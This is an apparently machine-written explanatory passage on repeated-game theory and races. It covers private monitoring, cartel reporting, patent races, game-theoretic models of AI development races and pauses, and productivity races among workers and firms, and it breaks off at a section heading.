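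If lags have no upper limit, or some signals never arrive, no waiting time guarantees that everyone has the news, but waiting still makes it likely. Very patient players can then sustain the usual range of outcomes in two cases. In the first, there are two players, and the signals that do arrive are almost perfectly accurate. In the second, the signals are noisier, but the players tell each other in every round what they have seen, and they stop cooperating in a thread if their reports disagree.

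## When each side sees something different

Waiting helps only if all players eventually see the same news. Under private monitoring they never do, because each player sees a signal that the others don't. In the standard case, which the economist George Stigler described in 1964, firms negotiate prices with their customers in secret, and each firm sees only its own sales. When a firm's sales fall, it can't tell whether a rival undercut it or its customers need less, and its rivals don't know that its sales fell.

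### A threat that nobody wants to carry out

Suppose both rivals follow grim trigger with δ = 0.9. Each sees the other's action correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both show restraint in round 1, but one of them mistakenly sees the other defect.

Under grim trigger, this player should now race forever. But the player knows that the rival also follows grim trigger and therefore showed restraint, so the signal must be false. The rival has probably seen a good signal and is about to show restraint again. Racing from now on would give the player an average payoff of about 1.4, because the rival would almost certainly notice and retaliate. Ignoring the signal and continuing with grim trigger would give about 2.7.

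The player therefore ignores the signal, and the rival can predict this. If bad signals in round 1 have no consequences, both players should race in that round, so the plan fails.

More accurate signals don't solve the problem. Nobody races under the plan, so a bad signal must be an error, even if only one signal in a million is wrong. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Topics in Repeated Games* that grim trigger works with perfect signals but fails if there is any chance of independent errors.

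Green and Porter's firms avoid this problem because they all see the same price, so each expects the others to start the price war. Highly correlated private signals can work similarly, because a player who sees a bad signal expects the rival to have seen one too.

In 1991, Hitoshi Matsushima proved a more general result for games that, like the race, have a single stage-game equilibrium. He assumed that errors are independent and that any signal can follow any action. If players never randomize, and treat two histories differently only when they would infer different things about the rival's history from them, they must play the stage-game equilibrium in every round, however patient they are.

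### Making a bad signal mean something

Tadashi Sekiguchi found a way around this in 1997 by making each player uncertain about the other's strategy. In the running example with δ = 0.6 and 1% errors, each player can secretly randomize at the start, choosing grim trigger with a probability of about 54% and permanent racing otherwise. A bad signal in round 1 now reduces the chance that the rival follows grim trigger from 54% to about 1%, so the player wants to race.

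The threat also works later on. After a long run of good signals, a bad one may be an error, but the rival may also have had a false alarm and started racing. The two explanations are about equally likely. The player now puts the chance that the rival will show restraint in the next round at 49%, and restraint is worthwhile only above 54%.

At δ = 0.9, restraint is worthwhile whenever this chance is above about 7%. The player would therefore ignore the bad signal, and the threat would fail because the players are too patient. Sekiguchi's remedy resembles the threads that help when news arrives late. If the rivals split the game into five threads, each thread has a discount factor of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

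The average payoff in the example with δ = 0.6 is only about 1.86, because each player starts out racing 46% of the time. Sekiguchi showed that payoffs can come close to the full-cooperation payoff if errors are rare enough. But Wolitzky describes such constructions as delicate and hard to generalize.

### Making the rival indifferent

In 2002, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki constructed equilibria in which a player's best response doesn't depend on what the rival has seen, so players don't need to guess it. Game theorists call such equilibria belief-free.

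Take the running example with δ = 0.9 and an error rate of 10%. Both players start with restraint and follow two rules:

- After a bad signal, a player who has been showing restraint starts racing with a probability of 17%.
- After a good signal, a player who has been racing returns to restraint with a probability of 8.5%.

A player who races against a restrained rival gains 2 today. Racing also raises the chance of a bad signal from 10% to 90%, which makes the rival about 14 percentage points more likely to start racing. If the rival does, the player's average payoff falls from 2.75 to 1.125, which adds up to a loss of about 14.6 in today's terms. The expected loss from racing is therefore 2, which exactly cancels the gain. Since racing and restraint are equally good after every history, each player is willing to follow the rules, and both average 2.75.

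This equilibrium is fragile because the players have no positive reason to follow its rules. If a player's δ is slightly higher than the rival assumed when setting these probabilities, the player prefers restraint after every history and never punishes, so the rival can race freely. If δ is slightly lower, the player always races. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* shows how general this problem is. In a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, if private signals are independent and strategies must be optimal at every high discount factor, the only equilibrium outcome is racing in every round.

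Small random changes in payoffs cause a similar problem. Wolitzky asks why an indifferent player would choose an action based on an old, uninformative signal when a slight preference for one action at that moment could break the tie. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller 2017) showed that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, because small changes in opponents' behavior can upset them.

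### Limited memories and unlimited ones

Pęski (2012), in *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, proved a negative result that rules out both kinds of construction. It rests on three assumptions:

- Payoffs vary slightly at random from round to round.
- There are infinitely many possible signals, and they shade into one another, so that no dividing line separates signals that lead to clearly different beliefs about the others.
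- Players can sort past histories into only a finite number of categories.

Under these assumptions, players play a stage-game equilibrium in every round, whatever their discount factor. To punish after some signals but not others, a player needs a cutoff between them. Two signals on either side of the cutoff can lead to almost the same beliefs, and because of the random payoffs, a player with almost the same beliefs behaves in almost the same way. Any change in behaviour from signal to signal must therefore be gradual. But a player with finitely many categories can change behaviour only in jumps, so their behaviour can't depend on the signal.

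If any of the three assumptions fails, there are games with other equilibria. Signals with independent errors, as in the examples above, typically don't meet the condition on signals, so Pęski's result complements Matsushima's.

Players without such limits can do much better. In 2002, Michihiro Kandori wrote that one of the best-known open questions in economic theory was whether the folk theorem holds under general private monitoring. Sugaya (2022) proved in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that it does for two players, except in special cases, if each can receive enough different signals. In a race between two rivals with two actions each, six possible signals per player are enough. An earlier version, Sugaya (2011), covers any number of players.

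The strategies in the proof are demanding. They divide the game into long phases, and in each phase a player is either generous or harsh to the other. At the start of a phase, the players tell each other which they will be, and at the end they report what they have seen. They can communicate only through their actions in the game, which the other side may misread. The strategies must allow for these misreadings, and the players must be patient enough to care about what happens after a very long phase.

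### Comparing sales figures

Rivals who can talk can more simply announce what they have seen, which gives them a shared history. Olivier Compte proved a folk theorem for this case in 1998, as did Kandori and Matsushima. The approach works only if the players have a reason to report truthfully.

Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, studied how real cartels handled this. Besides the lysine cartel, they describe one in citric acid, whose members reported their sales every month to an executive of Hoffmann-La Roche and had the figures checked by independent Swiss auditors. As in the lysine cartel, companies that exceeded their quotas had to buy from the others. At a 1991 meeting, for example, the members decided that Haarmann & Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from ADM. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 had a similar system, with a fine of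 $4 for each excess ton.

Firms sometimes lied about their sales. The lysine producer Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. An audit can't easily prevent this, because a firm can use an invoice to prove that it made a sale but can't prove that it made no others.

In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, each firm pays the others a fixed amount for every unit it reports selling. With two firms and a payment of z, taking a customer from the other costs a firm 2z, because it pays z instead of receiving it. This removes the incentive to undercut but creates one to under-report. The cartel deters under-reporting by making its own collapse more likely when total reported sales are lower. A firm that exaggerates its sales to avoid a collapse risks pushing the total above the highest possible demand, which would show that a firm had lied.

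The scheme works if the firms are patient and demand doesn't vary too much. In a simple case where every level of demand within a range is equally likely, three firms can use it if the highest level is less than three times the lowest, and four firms can use it if the highest is less than twice the lowest. Collusion sometimes ends because demand was low, even though every firm reported truthfully. As with false alarms under shared signals, the resulting loss does not disappear as the firms become more patient.

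### Records that players can edit

In a large community, people often deal with strangers and have to rely on records of those strangers' past conduct. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studied what happens when players can edit their records, for example when a firm persuades customers to delete bad reviews. In each round, every player meets a new partner and sees only the partner's record, not their age or what they have deleted. Some players leave after each round, and newcomers replace them.

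Pei proved that players who can erase signals almost never cooperate if they live long enough. A player can always delete the latest signal and keep the old record, so the average future payoff the player can expect from the record never falls. Cooperating is worthwhile only if it is likely to raise that expected payoff.

With the running example's payoffs, restraint lowers a player's payoff by at least 1 in the current round, so at δ = 0.9 it must raise the expected value of the player's record by at least 0.11. That value can rise by at most 4, from 1 to 5. The expected number of rounds in which a player shows restraint is therefore at most 36, however long the player stays. If players stay for 1,000 rounds on average, they show restraint in less than 4% of all rounds.

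The ability to add signals has the same effect if the signals are noisy. A record's value then never rises, because a player could have added the later signals earlier. To deter racing, the record must lose value after bad signals, but noise sometimes produces bad signals even after restraint. These losses can't continue forever, so racing can't be deterred indefinitely. But if signals are perfect and players can only add to them, a version of grim trigger can sustain full cooperation, because nobody can remove the evidence of a breach.

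Players with a medium lifespan can sustain some cooperation. When payoffs are like those of the running example, signals are accurate and players can only erase, newcomers hold back until they earn their first good signal and race from then on. Newcomers always hold back against established players, which rewards those players for having earned a good signal. If everyone lives very long, there are too few newcomers to provide this reward.

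### What people do with private signals

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect, public and private monitoring in the laboratory. The numbers come from the 2015 working paper. The 206 participants at New York University played games with a 90% chance of another round after each one. Under public and private monitoring, each signal about a player's action was wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both signals under public monitoring, while under private monitoring each saw only the signal about the other player's action.

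| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1, last four games | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds, last four games | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

People cooperated about as much with private signals as with perfect ones, despite the theoretical obstacles. Across all rounds, cooperation did not differ statistically significantly between private and public monitoring. Partners chose the same action in 66% of cases under private monitoring, compared with 71% under public monitoring.

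The participants reacted most strongly when monitoring was perfect, so they do not seem to have used the simplest belief-free strategies. Those strategies require players to react more strongly to a noisy signal than to a perfect one, because otherwise the noisy signal would not deter racing.

Under private monitoring, the most common cooperative strategy was to keep a running count of good and bad signals and defect when the bad ones outnumbered the good ones. An estimated 20% of players used it. Another 10% stopped cooperating for good only after three bad signals in a row, and an estimated 27% always defected. A bad signal was therefore evidence about the partner, much as in Sekiguchi's construction, where each player may have chosen to race from the start.

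Cooperation was fairly easy to sustain in this experiment. On the scale of the running example, racing alone paid about 3.7 instead of 5, and holding back alone paid about 0.3 instead of 0. *Private Monitoring Revisited*, a later experiment with several sets of payoffs, found that people cooperated more with public signals than with private ones only when cooperation was costly relative to its benefit.

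Private information undermines cooperation more when partners keep changing. John Duffy and Jack Ochs had people in groups of 6 or 14 play each round with a randomly chosen member of their group, so each player saw only what their own partners did. In theory, the players could have sustained cooperation by defecting against everyone once any partner had defected against them, but Aoyagi and colleagues report that they failed to sustain it.

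## Races with lasting leads and a final winner

In almost all the games so far, racing in one round gave a player no lead in the next. But progress in a race accumulates, and a lead may raise a player's later payoffs or weaken the rival's ability to punish. A race can also reach an absorbing state, which the players can never leave. After a decisive military victory, for example, the loser can no longer punish the winner.

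### When a breach can win the race

Suppose a player in the running example breaks the agreement. With probability μ (mu), the breach wins a decisive lead before the rival can respond, and the winner gets w in every later round. Otherwise, both race forever and get P each. Restraint is at least as good as the breach if

(1 − δ)T + δ[μw + (1 − μ)P] ≤ R.

Let w be 5, so that the winner gets forever what a lone racer normally gets for one round. The condition then becomes δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − μ)). The last column of the table gives the risk-dominance threshold, assuming the loser gets 0 forever and neither side wins if both race from the start.

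| Chance that a breach wins (μ) | Lowest δ for restraint | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.83 | None |
| 50% | None | None |

At μ = 50%, a breach leads to an even chance of 5 or 1 per round. The average of 3 matches the long-run payoff from restraint, and the player also gains 2 immediately, so no discount factor below 1 makes restraint the better choice. Trust already fails at μ = 40%.

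A bigger prize lowers the limit on μ. For very patient players, μ must be below (R − P)/(w − P), which is 10% if w is 21 and 2% if w is 101. Patience can also make a breach more attractive. With w = 21 and μ = 25%, a breach is worth an average of 5.5 per round at δ = 0.5 but 5.9 at δ = 0.9, because patient players care more about the permanent prize.

Rivals can fix this by lowering μ, for example by detecting breaches sooner, or by lowering w. If the winner had to share enough of the prize to bring w down to 3, sufficiently patient rivals could sustain restraint at any μ below 1. But if nobody can punish the winner, the winner has no reason to keep a promise to share.

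### Why the folk theorem needs leads to fade

In a stochastic game, payoffs depend on a changing state, such as who is ahead. Dutta (1995) proved in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* that patient players can sustain the usual wide range of outcomes in many of these games. The result requires that no single player can stop the game from eventually moving from any state to any other, as Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) explain in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*. The starting state then hardly affects what very patient players can get or force on each other.

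In the running example, suppose a breach is certain to win a lead worth 5 per round, but the lead has a 10% chance of disappearing after each round, and both sides then race forever. The leader does well for about ten rounds and badly afterwards. The later losses deter a breach if δ is at least about 0.92. This threshold rises to about 0.99 if the chance of losing the lead is only 1% per round, and no δ is high enough if the lead never disappears.

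Some real leads fade. Fudenberg and Yamamoto mention a model in which firms gain know-how with each sale but can lose it through "organizational forgetting". They extended Dutta's result to noisy public signals, under conditions similar to those for ordinary repeated games. Yamamoto (2014), in *Stochastic Games with Hidden States*, covers players who receive only noisy public information about the state. The players' initial beliefs must also stop mattering in the long run there.

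Both whether the state changes and how fast it changes matter. A lead that takes decades to fade is effectively permanent for players who discount the future at an ordinary rate, however often they meet. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, therefore studied players who move very often while the state changes slowly. To prove a folk theorem for this case, they first had to redefine the range of achievable payoffs.

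The general guarantee does not hold for games with an absorbing state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-off game can be seen as the first round of a stochastic game that then enters an absorbing state, so patience may not help in such games. Restraint can still be an equilibrium, as in the first rows of the table above, but this depends on the details of the race.

### Patent races: sprinting, leapfrogging and giving up

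In the 1983 paper *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied when firms racing for a patent compete hard and when all but one soon drop out.

In their simplest model, a firm's hazard rate, its chance of making the discovery at any moment, rises with the time it has spent on research. The patent is worth pursuing for one firm alone, but if two firms kept going until one succeeded, both would expect a loss. A tiny head start then decides the race. The leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a rival. The follower would have to quit at that point, so it does better to quit at once, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

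A follower competes if it has some chance of taking the lead. It can have one if the research has two stages and a lucky follower may complete the first before the leader does, or if firms learn of each other's progress late. In a model with such a delay, each firm advances by zero, one or two steps per period and sees only afterwards what the other did. Suppose the patent is worth 10, one step costs 1, and two steps cost 3. The leader has one step to go and the follower has two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further gets the patent, and a draw is settled by chance.

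When the follower is one step behind, the leader would prefer to take a single cheap step, but a follower who expected this would sprint and draw level. If the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would give up and the sprint would be wasted. In equilibrium, each therefore sprints with 40% probability; otherwise, the leader takes one step and the follower gives up. A follower who is two or more steps behind always gives up, and the leader then proceeds at the cheap pace. Firms that are level both sprint if they are close enough to the finish, and a more valuable patent lengthens the stretch over which they do so. As the delay in seeing each other's progress approaches zero, followers give up however small the gap.

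Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, let two players take turns to move towards a finishing line and found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner's conduct only in the first stage of the race, if at all. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis that describes the joint work, explains that being ahead depends on distance, but also on how much each player values the prize, how patient each is, and how efficiently each makes progress. A player who is further from the line but much keener to win can make the other give up.

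These results are less extreme when progress depends partly on chance. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition*. Vickers's thesis describes a tug-of-war in which a player wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead. Once one player has a lead, both reduce their effort, though neither stops, and the leader will very probably win.

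These models contain no agreements. In their simplest model, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues even assume that a firm that stops research can never resume it, which rules out the threats of a repeated game. The results still reveal a problem with such threats, because a laggard who would give up anyway can't deter the leader by threatening to race. Rivals who are nearly level can make that threat, but they also have the most to gain from a sprint.

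### AI as a race run in a single move

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents an early model of the AI race without threats. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e is their enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

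If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/m, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by s × e. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by x/n. The two effects balance at s = m/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. The table gives the chance of disaster for m = 2 and e = 1, using the paper's formulas.

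| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge raises the risk here because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Lower enmity (e) reduces the risk, which falls from 50% at e = 1 to zero at e = 0.5 when there are two teams, m = 1 and no information.

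In this model, even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, which causes much of the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, varied the advantage of a small lead. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a larger chance of victory.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety levels only once, so no team can respond if a rival cuts safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might agree on more safety than the equilibrium provides, but we can't tell from the model whether teams would keep such an agreement.

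### A deal in a race with an unknown finish

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, criticise static race models for their "finite, known endpoints". In real arms races, nobody knows how long the contest will last, and its length depends on what the rivals do. Their own model still has a final winner, but the rivals don't know when the race will end.

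Two states accumulate AI knowledge, and one starts ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Any new discovery at the frontier has a fixed chance of being "transformative AI". Once that happens, neither state makes any more decisions, and in every later period the winner receives a benefit and the loser suffers a loss. Research also sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

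Grim trigger can support a deal despite the absorbing state. The laggard stops its research, and the leader hands it one older piece of knowledge after each new discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race until one wins. The leader gains because it is certain to win and suffers fewer accidents, and the laggard gains because it gets knowledge without paying for research.

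Whether the deal works depends on the size of the gap. In one numerical example, δ is 0.95, research succeeds in 40% of periods, and a tenth of discoveries lead to transformative AI, so a leader researching alone would need 25 periods on average to get there. The deal works if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win a race that it would rather stop sharing. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the deal fails at every gap because the leader has too little to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore help a deal of this kind.

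Sharing knowledge with the laggard can sustain cooperation where paying it money fails. Under a cash deal the gap grows, and once the laggard is too far behind to race, the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and breaks the deal earlier, so cooperation unravels as it does before a known last round. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking the deal.

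Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states gave up nuclear weapons and got access to civilian nuclear technology. They acknowledge that at least one historian rejects this reading of the treaty. In their model, only the laggard holds back, while the leader continues towards transformative AI. The deal makes the race safer and settles who wins it, but it does not stop AI development, as some proposals aim to do.

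### Would superintelligence end the game?

Two forum essays reach opposite conclusions about whether rival states or companies could sustain a pause. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a pause would need four conditions, none of which holds: the game continues indefinitely, compliance can be verified, pausing is the rational choice, and uncertainty favours caution. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* accepts that the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would settle the contest, but disputes what the winner would get.

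*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* claims that once a leader passes some threshold of capability, trailing actors can't keep up and will eventually capitulate. A footnote adds that the folk theorem requires a positive probability that the game never ends, and that this probability is zero if the chance of someone reaching the threshold doesn't fall over time.

The footnote is wrong about the folk theorem, since grim trigger can sustain restraint even if a constant chance of ending makes the game certain to stop eventually. Its better point is that this game ends because a player chooses to win it, which is the problem μ and w capture. An absorbing state therefore defeats restraint only if a breach is likely enough to reach it in time and the prize is large enough.

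The same essay argues that a program to build superintelligence would be harder to detect than a nuclear attack. Everyone would notice the attack within minutes, but the program could look like ordinary AI development or safety research until it succeeded. A commenter replies that states could verify a pause by banning very advanced chip factories and giant data centres. The essay's author answers that the threshold is a level of capability, which a breakthrough in methods might reach with less computing power.

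*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, proposes limits on the scale of AI training and on dangerous research. Some deals may not need perfect verification. In an extension of Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can do research in secret, and the deal still holds for some parameter values, for instance if transformative AI is probably far off. But secret research is less likely to win the race for a laggard than for an equal rival, because the laggard starts from behind.

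*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* calls a pause "robustly dominated", which would mean that racing is better whatever the rival does. Its argument supports only the weaker claim that racing is better under minimax regret. This rule, used when probabilities are unknown, picks the action whose worst possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what a player gets and the best it could have got. A player who pauses may regret losing superintelligence to a rival, while a player who defects risks only sanctions or a military strike.

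A commenter points out that this comparison leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of its AI, and the author concedes that the model assumes a positive prize. With catastrophe included, the same rule can recommend the opposite. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9, a player who pauses can regret at most 2, by losing a race it could have won. A player who races can regret 9, by causing a catastrophe when the rival would have held back.

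The prisoner's dilemma is nevertheless a common way to describe the AI race, as in the title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, whether the description fits depends on p, the chance that the winner loses control. Both sides get 0 if neither builds superintelligence. With the payoffs above, a side that builds it alone gets an expected payoff of (1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p. This is negative once p exceeds 10%, so a player who expects the rival to pause should pause too.

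The game is then a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other. Both sides pausing is an equilibrium that doesn't depend on a threat of punishment, so it holds even though the loser of a race could never retaliate. In general, the crossover is at p = W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from a catastrophe. The essay's author notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

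The crossover depends heavily on the ratio of D to W. One commenter suggests that winning could be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, since the winner might control vast resources or live far longer. The crossover would then be 50%, close to the figure given by Hunter Ash, a sceptic of AI treaties whose view the essay is meant to refute.

**Uncertainty.** *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* claims that a player can pause only if it is nearly certain that the rival won't defect, and that nobody can be that certain. In the stag hunt, this claim holds only when p is near the crossover. With the payoffs above and an even chance of winning if both race, pausing is the better choice if the probability that the rival will pause is at least (1 − p)/(9p). This threshold is 100% at the crossover, 63% at p = 15% and 44% at p = 20%.

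The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the crossover, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out, but it does affect how much trust a player needs. If losing were worth −3 instead of −1, the trust needed would rise from 44% to 62%. The sucker's payoff has the same role in the repeated race.

A pause could also end because it succeeds. If safety research brings p down, the stag hunt eventually turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both sides expect to race once p has fallen to 5%, and that race would be worth −0.45 to each. Building alone today is worth 1 − 10p, so if neither side discounts the future, a pause today requires p to be at least 14.5% instead of 10%. Rivals who want to hold back until AI is safer therefore need a plan for when the pause ends.

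## Productivity races between workers and between firms

Most races between colleagues or competing companies never produce a final winner. Fruit pickers work alongside the same people the next day, and firms face the same competitors the next year, so the standard theory of repeated games should fit these races better than it fits a race to superintelligence.

In a productivity race, each party's reward depends on its output or costs relative to its rivals'. The parties may then work harder or invest more than they would if they decided together. The running example's payoffs can describe two workers. If both work at a normal pace, each gets 3. If both speed up, neither gets ahead, so their pay stays the same, but the extra effort lowers each worker's payoff by 2, to 1. A worker who speeds up alone gains 4 in pay and loses 2 to the extra effort, ending up with 5. The colleague loses 3 in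 pay and gets 0.

These payoffs leave out everyone outside the race. When both workers speed up, their employer gets more output for the same pay, and firms that compete to cut costs often pass some of the savings on to customers. Restraint can therefore help the racers but harm others, as a price cartel does.

### Fruit pickers who could see each other

The best field evidence comes from a British fruit farm. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, compared the pickers' output under two pay schemes. Under the first, the rate per kilo fell when average productivity in the field that day rose. The farm then switched to ordinary piece rates, under which a picker's pay didn't depend on how fast the others worked.

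Under the relative scheme, a picker's hourly pay was essentially w × y/ȳ, where w is a fixed amount, y is the picker's own output per hour and ȳ is the average. If everyone picked twice as fast, their pay would not change. But if one picker out of 40 picked 10% more, the average would rise by only 0.25%, and that picker would earn about 9.7% more. Selfish pickers therefore had almost as much reason to work hard as under piece rates.

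Yet the average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher under piece rates, because the pickers had been holding back under relative pay. They held back less than would have been best for them as a group, and they held back more when they worked alongside friends.

A comparison of two crops suggests that kindness alone does not explain why the pickers held back. One crop grew on plants low enough for the pickers to see each other, and the other grew on tall, dense shrubs that hid them. The pay scheme affected productivity only where they could see each other. A picker who simply cared about the others would have held back behind the shrubs too. The comparison also makes it less likely that practice or riper fruit caused the increase in productivity, since these would probably have raised it on both crops.

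The formula for missed breaches predicts this, because the chance of noticing a fast picker behind the shrubs is close to zero. But visibility could also have worked through embarrassment, which doesn't require any future interaction.

The study doesn't show how patience affected the pickers' restraint, because Bandiera and colleagues did not vary how long the pickers expected to work together. The pickers had seasonal contracts, so they knew the job would end. But the switch to piece rates came midway through the season, so we can't tell whether restraint would have unravelled as the end approached.

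### An output ceiling in a machine shop

The sociologist Donald Roy saw a stricter form of restraint while working as a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945. He kept notes for ten months without telling his coworkers or managers, and published the results as *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). The shop paid by the piece but guaranteed operators 85 cents an hour.

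Roy's output reached or exceeded that guaranteed rate in 669 hours of piecework. It was worth between $1.25 and $1.34 in 74% of those hours, and more than that in only an hour and a half. The operators had agreed on a ceiling, and on well-paid jobs they worked up to it but not beyond it. On badly paid jobs they gave up and relied on the guarantee, so Roy's output in the other half of the piecework hours was often worth only 35 to 54 cents. The figures cover one person's work, but Roy reports that the day-shift operator of the same drill produced about as much and that the pattern was normal in the shop.

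The operators feared that if anyone earned more, management would time the job again and cut its rate. One worker's high output could therefore reduce the pay of everyone who did the same job later. The fast worker would bear some of that loss too, so an operator might have kept to the ceiling even without pressure from colleagues.

Conditions in the shop favoured long-term cooperation. Workers could not easily leave their jobs during the war, and nearly all belonged to the union. This fits the idea that patience sustains restraint, but Roy had no similar shop with high turnover for comparison.

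### Long hours as a signal

Workers sometimes race to show how able they are. *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976) models employers who can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from how fast people are willing to work. Abler workers choose a faster assembly line than they would like, because on a slower one they would be paid like less able colleagues.

A small example with working hours shows how this happens. Suppose hard-working employees like to work 50 hours a week and others 40. Working d hours more than one likes lowers one's payoff by d²/10 points, and a reputation for hard work raises it by 40. If the hard workers worked 50 hours, the others would imitate them, losing 10 points to gain 40. At 60 hours, the others would lose 40 points by imitating, so they would no longer gain overall. The hard workers therefore have to work 60 hours to stand out, ten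 more than they like.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, applied this idea to large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote associates (junior lawyers) who are inclined to work very hard, and they use billable hours as an indicator of this inclination. Data from two large firms supported the conclusion that associates therefore work inefficiently long hours.

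Hours mattered, but partners considered the quality of an associate's work most important, according to the Boston Fed's *Rat Race* (1997), a short account of the study. Heavy workloads may also help a firm find out sooner who would make a good partner, in which case some of the extra hours are useful.

Repeated interaction does little to help associates limit their hours. After a probationary period, the firm either makes them partners or requires them to leave, so the contest has a known end and a lasting prize. A patient associate values that prize more and so has more reason to work long hours. A cap on hours would relieve associates, but partners would lose a signal they use to decide whom to promote.

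Rebitzer and Taylor, in *Do Labor Markets Provide Enough Short Hour Jobs?*, studied employers who treat a preference for short hours as a clue to how a worker will respond to incentives. Workers may therefore hide that preference, and the market may offer too few jobs with short hours, especially where wages are high.

### Why investment is harder to restrain than prices

An agreement not to invest in cheaper production is harder to keep than an agreement not to undercut each other, because firms can often see a price cut quickly, match it within days and later raise their prices again.

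Such investment is often hidden. A firm can install software or reorganise a department without its rivals noticing until the effects reach the market. If rivals take three years to notice, cooperation in the running example requires a yearly δ of at least 0.79 instead of 0.5.

A firm that breaks the agreement also keeps its lower costs when its rivals retaliate, so the punishment hurts it less. If the firm got 2 per round during the punishment instead of 1, the critical discount factor would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. If it got 3, no threat of this kind would work.

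Finally, investment is hard to reverse. Firms that start a price war after a false alarm can end it a few months later, but firms that replace their equipment or staff can't easily go back. They therefore can't use the short punishments that make restraint worthwhile when signals are noisy.

### A race to automate

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a race of this kind, in which N identical firms decide once what share of their jobs to automate. Each automated job saves a firm s, the difference between the wage w and the cost of the AI. But the worker who loses the job then spends less, which reduces the industry's revenue by

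ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

Here λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace. The firms divide the industry's revenue equally, so the firm that automates the job bears only ℓ/N of this loss, and its rivals bear the rest.

Each further job is harder to automate, and k sets how quickly the difficulty rises. A firm does best by automating a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, whatever the others do. The firms' joint profit would be highest if each automated a share (s − ℓ)/k.

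With a wage of 1, AI costs of 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, seven firms and k = 1, the saving s is 0.7 and the loss ℓ is 0.35. Each firm then automates 65% of its jobs, although all seven would profit more at 35%. Workers lose as well, so restraint would also help people outside the race. Customers may be an exception, because prices fall if AI also raises output per job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates this gain.

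The result depends on how well displaced workers do. If they moved to better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because past layoffs caused large, lasting losses of earnings. They also note that displacement has not yet reached the scale at which the effect they describe would visibly reduce profits.

### Would repetition change the result?

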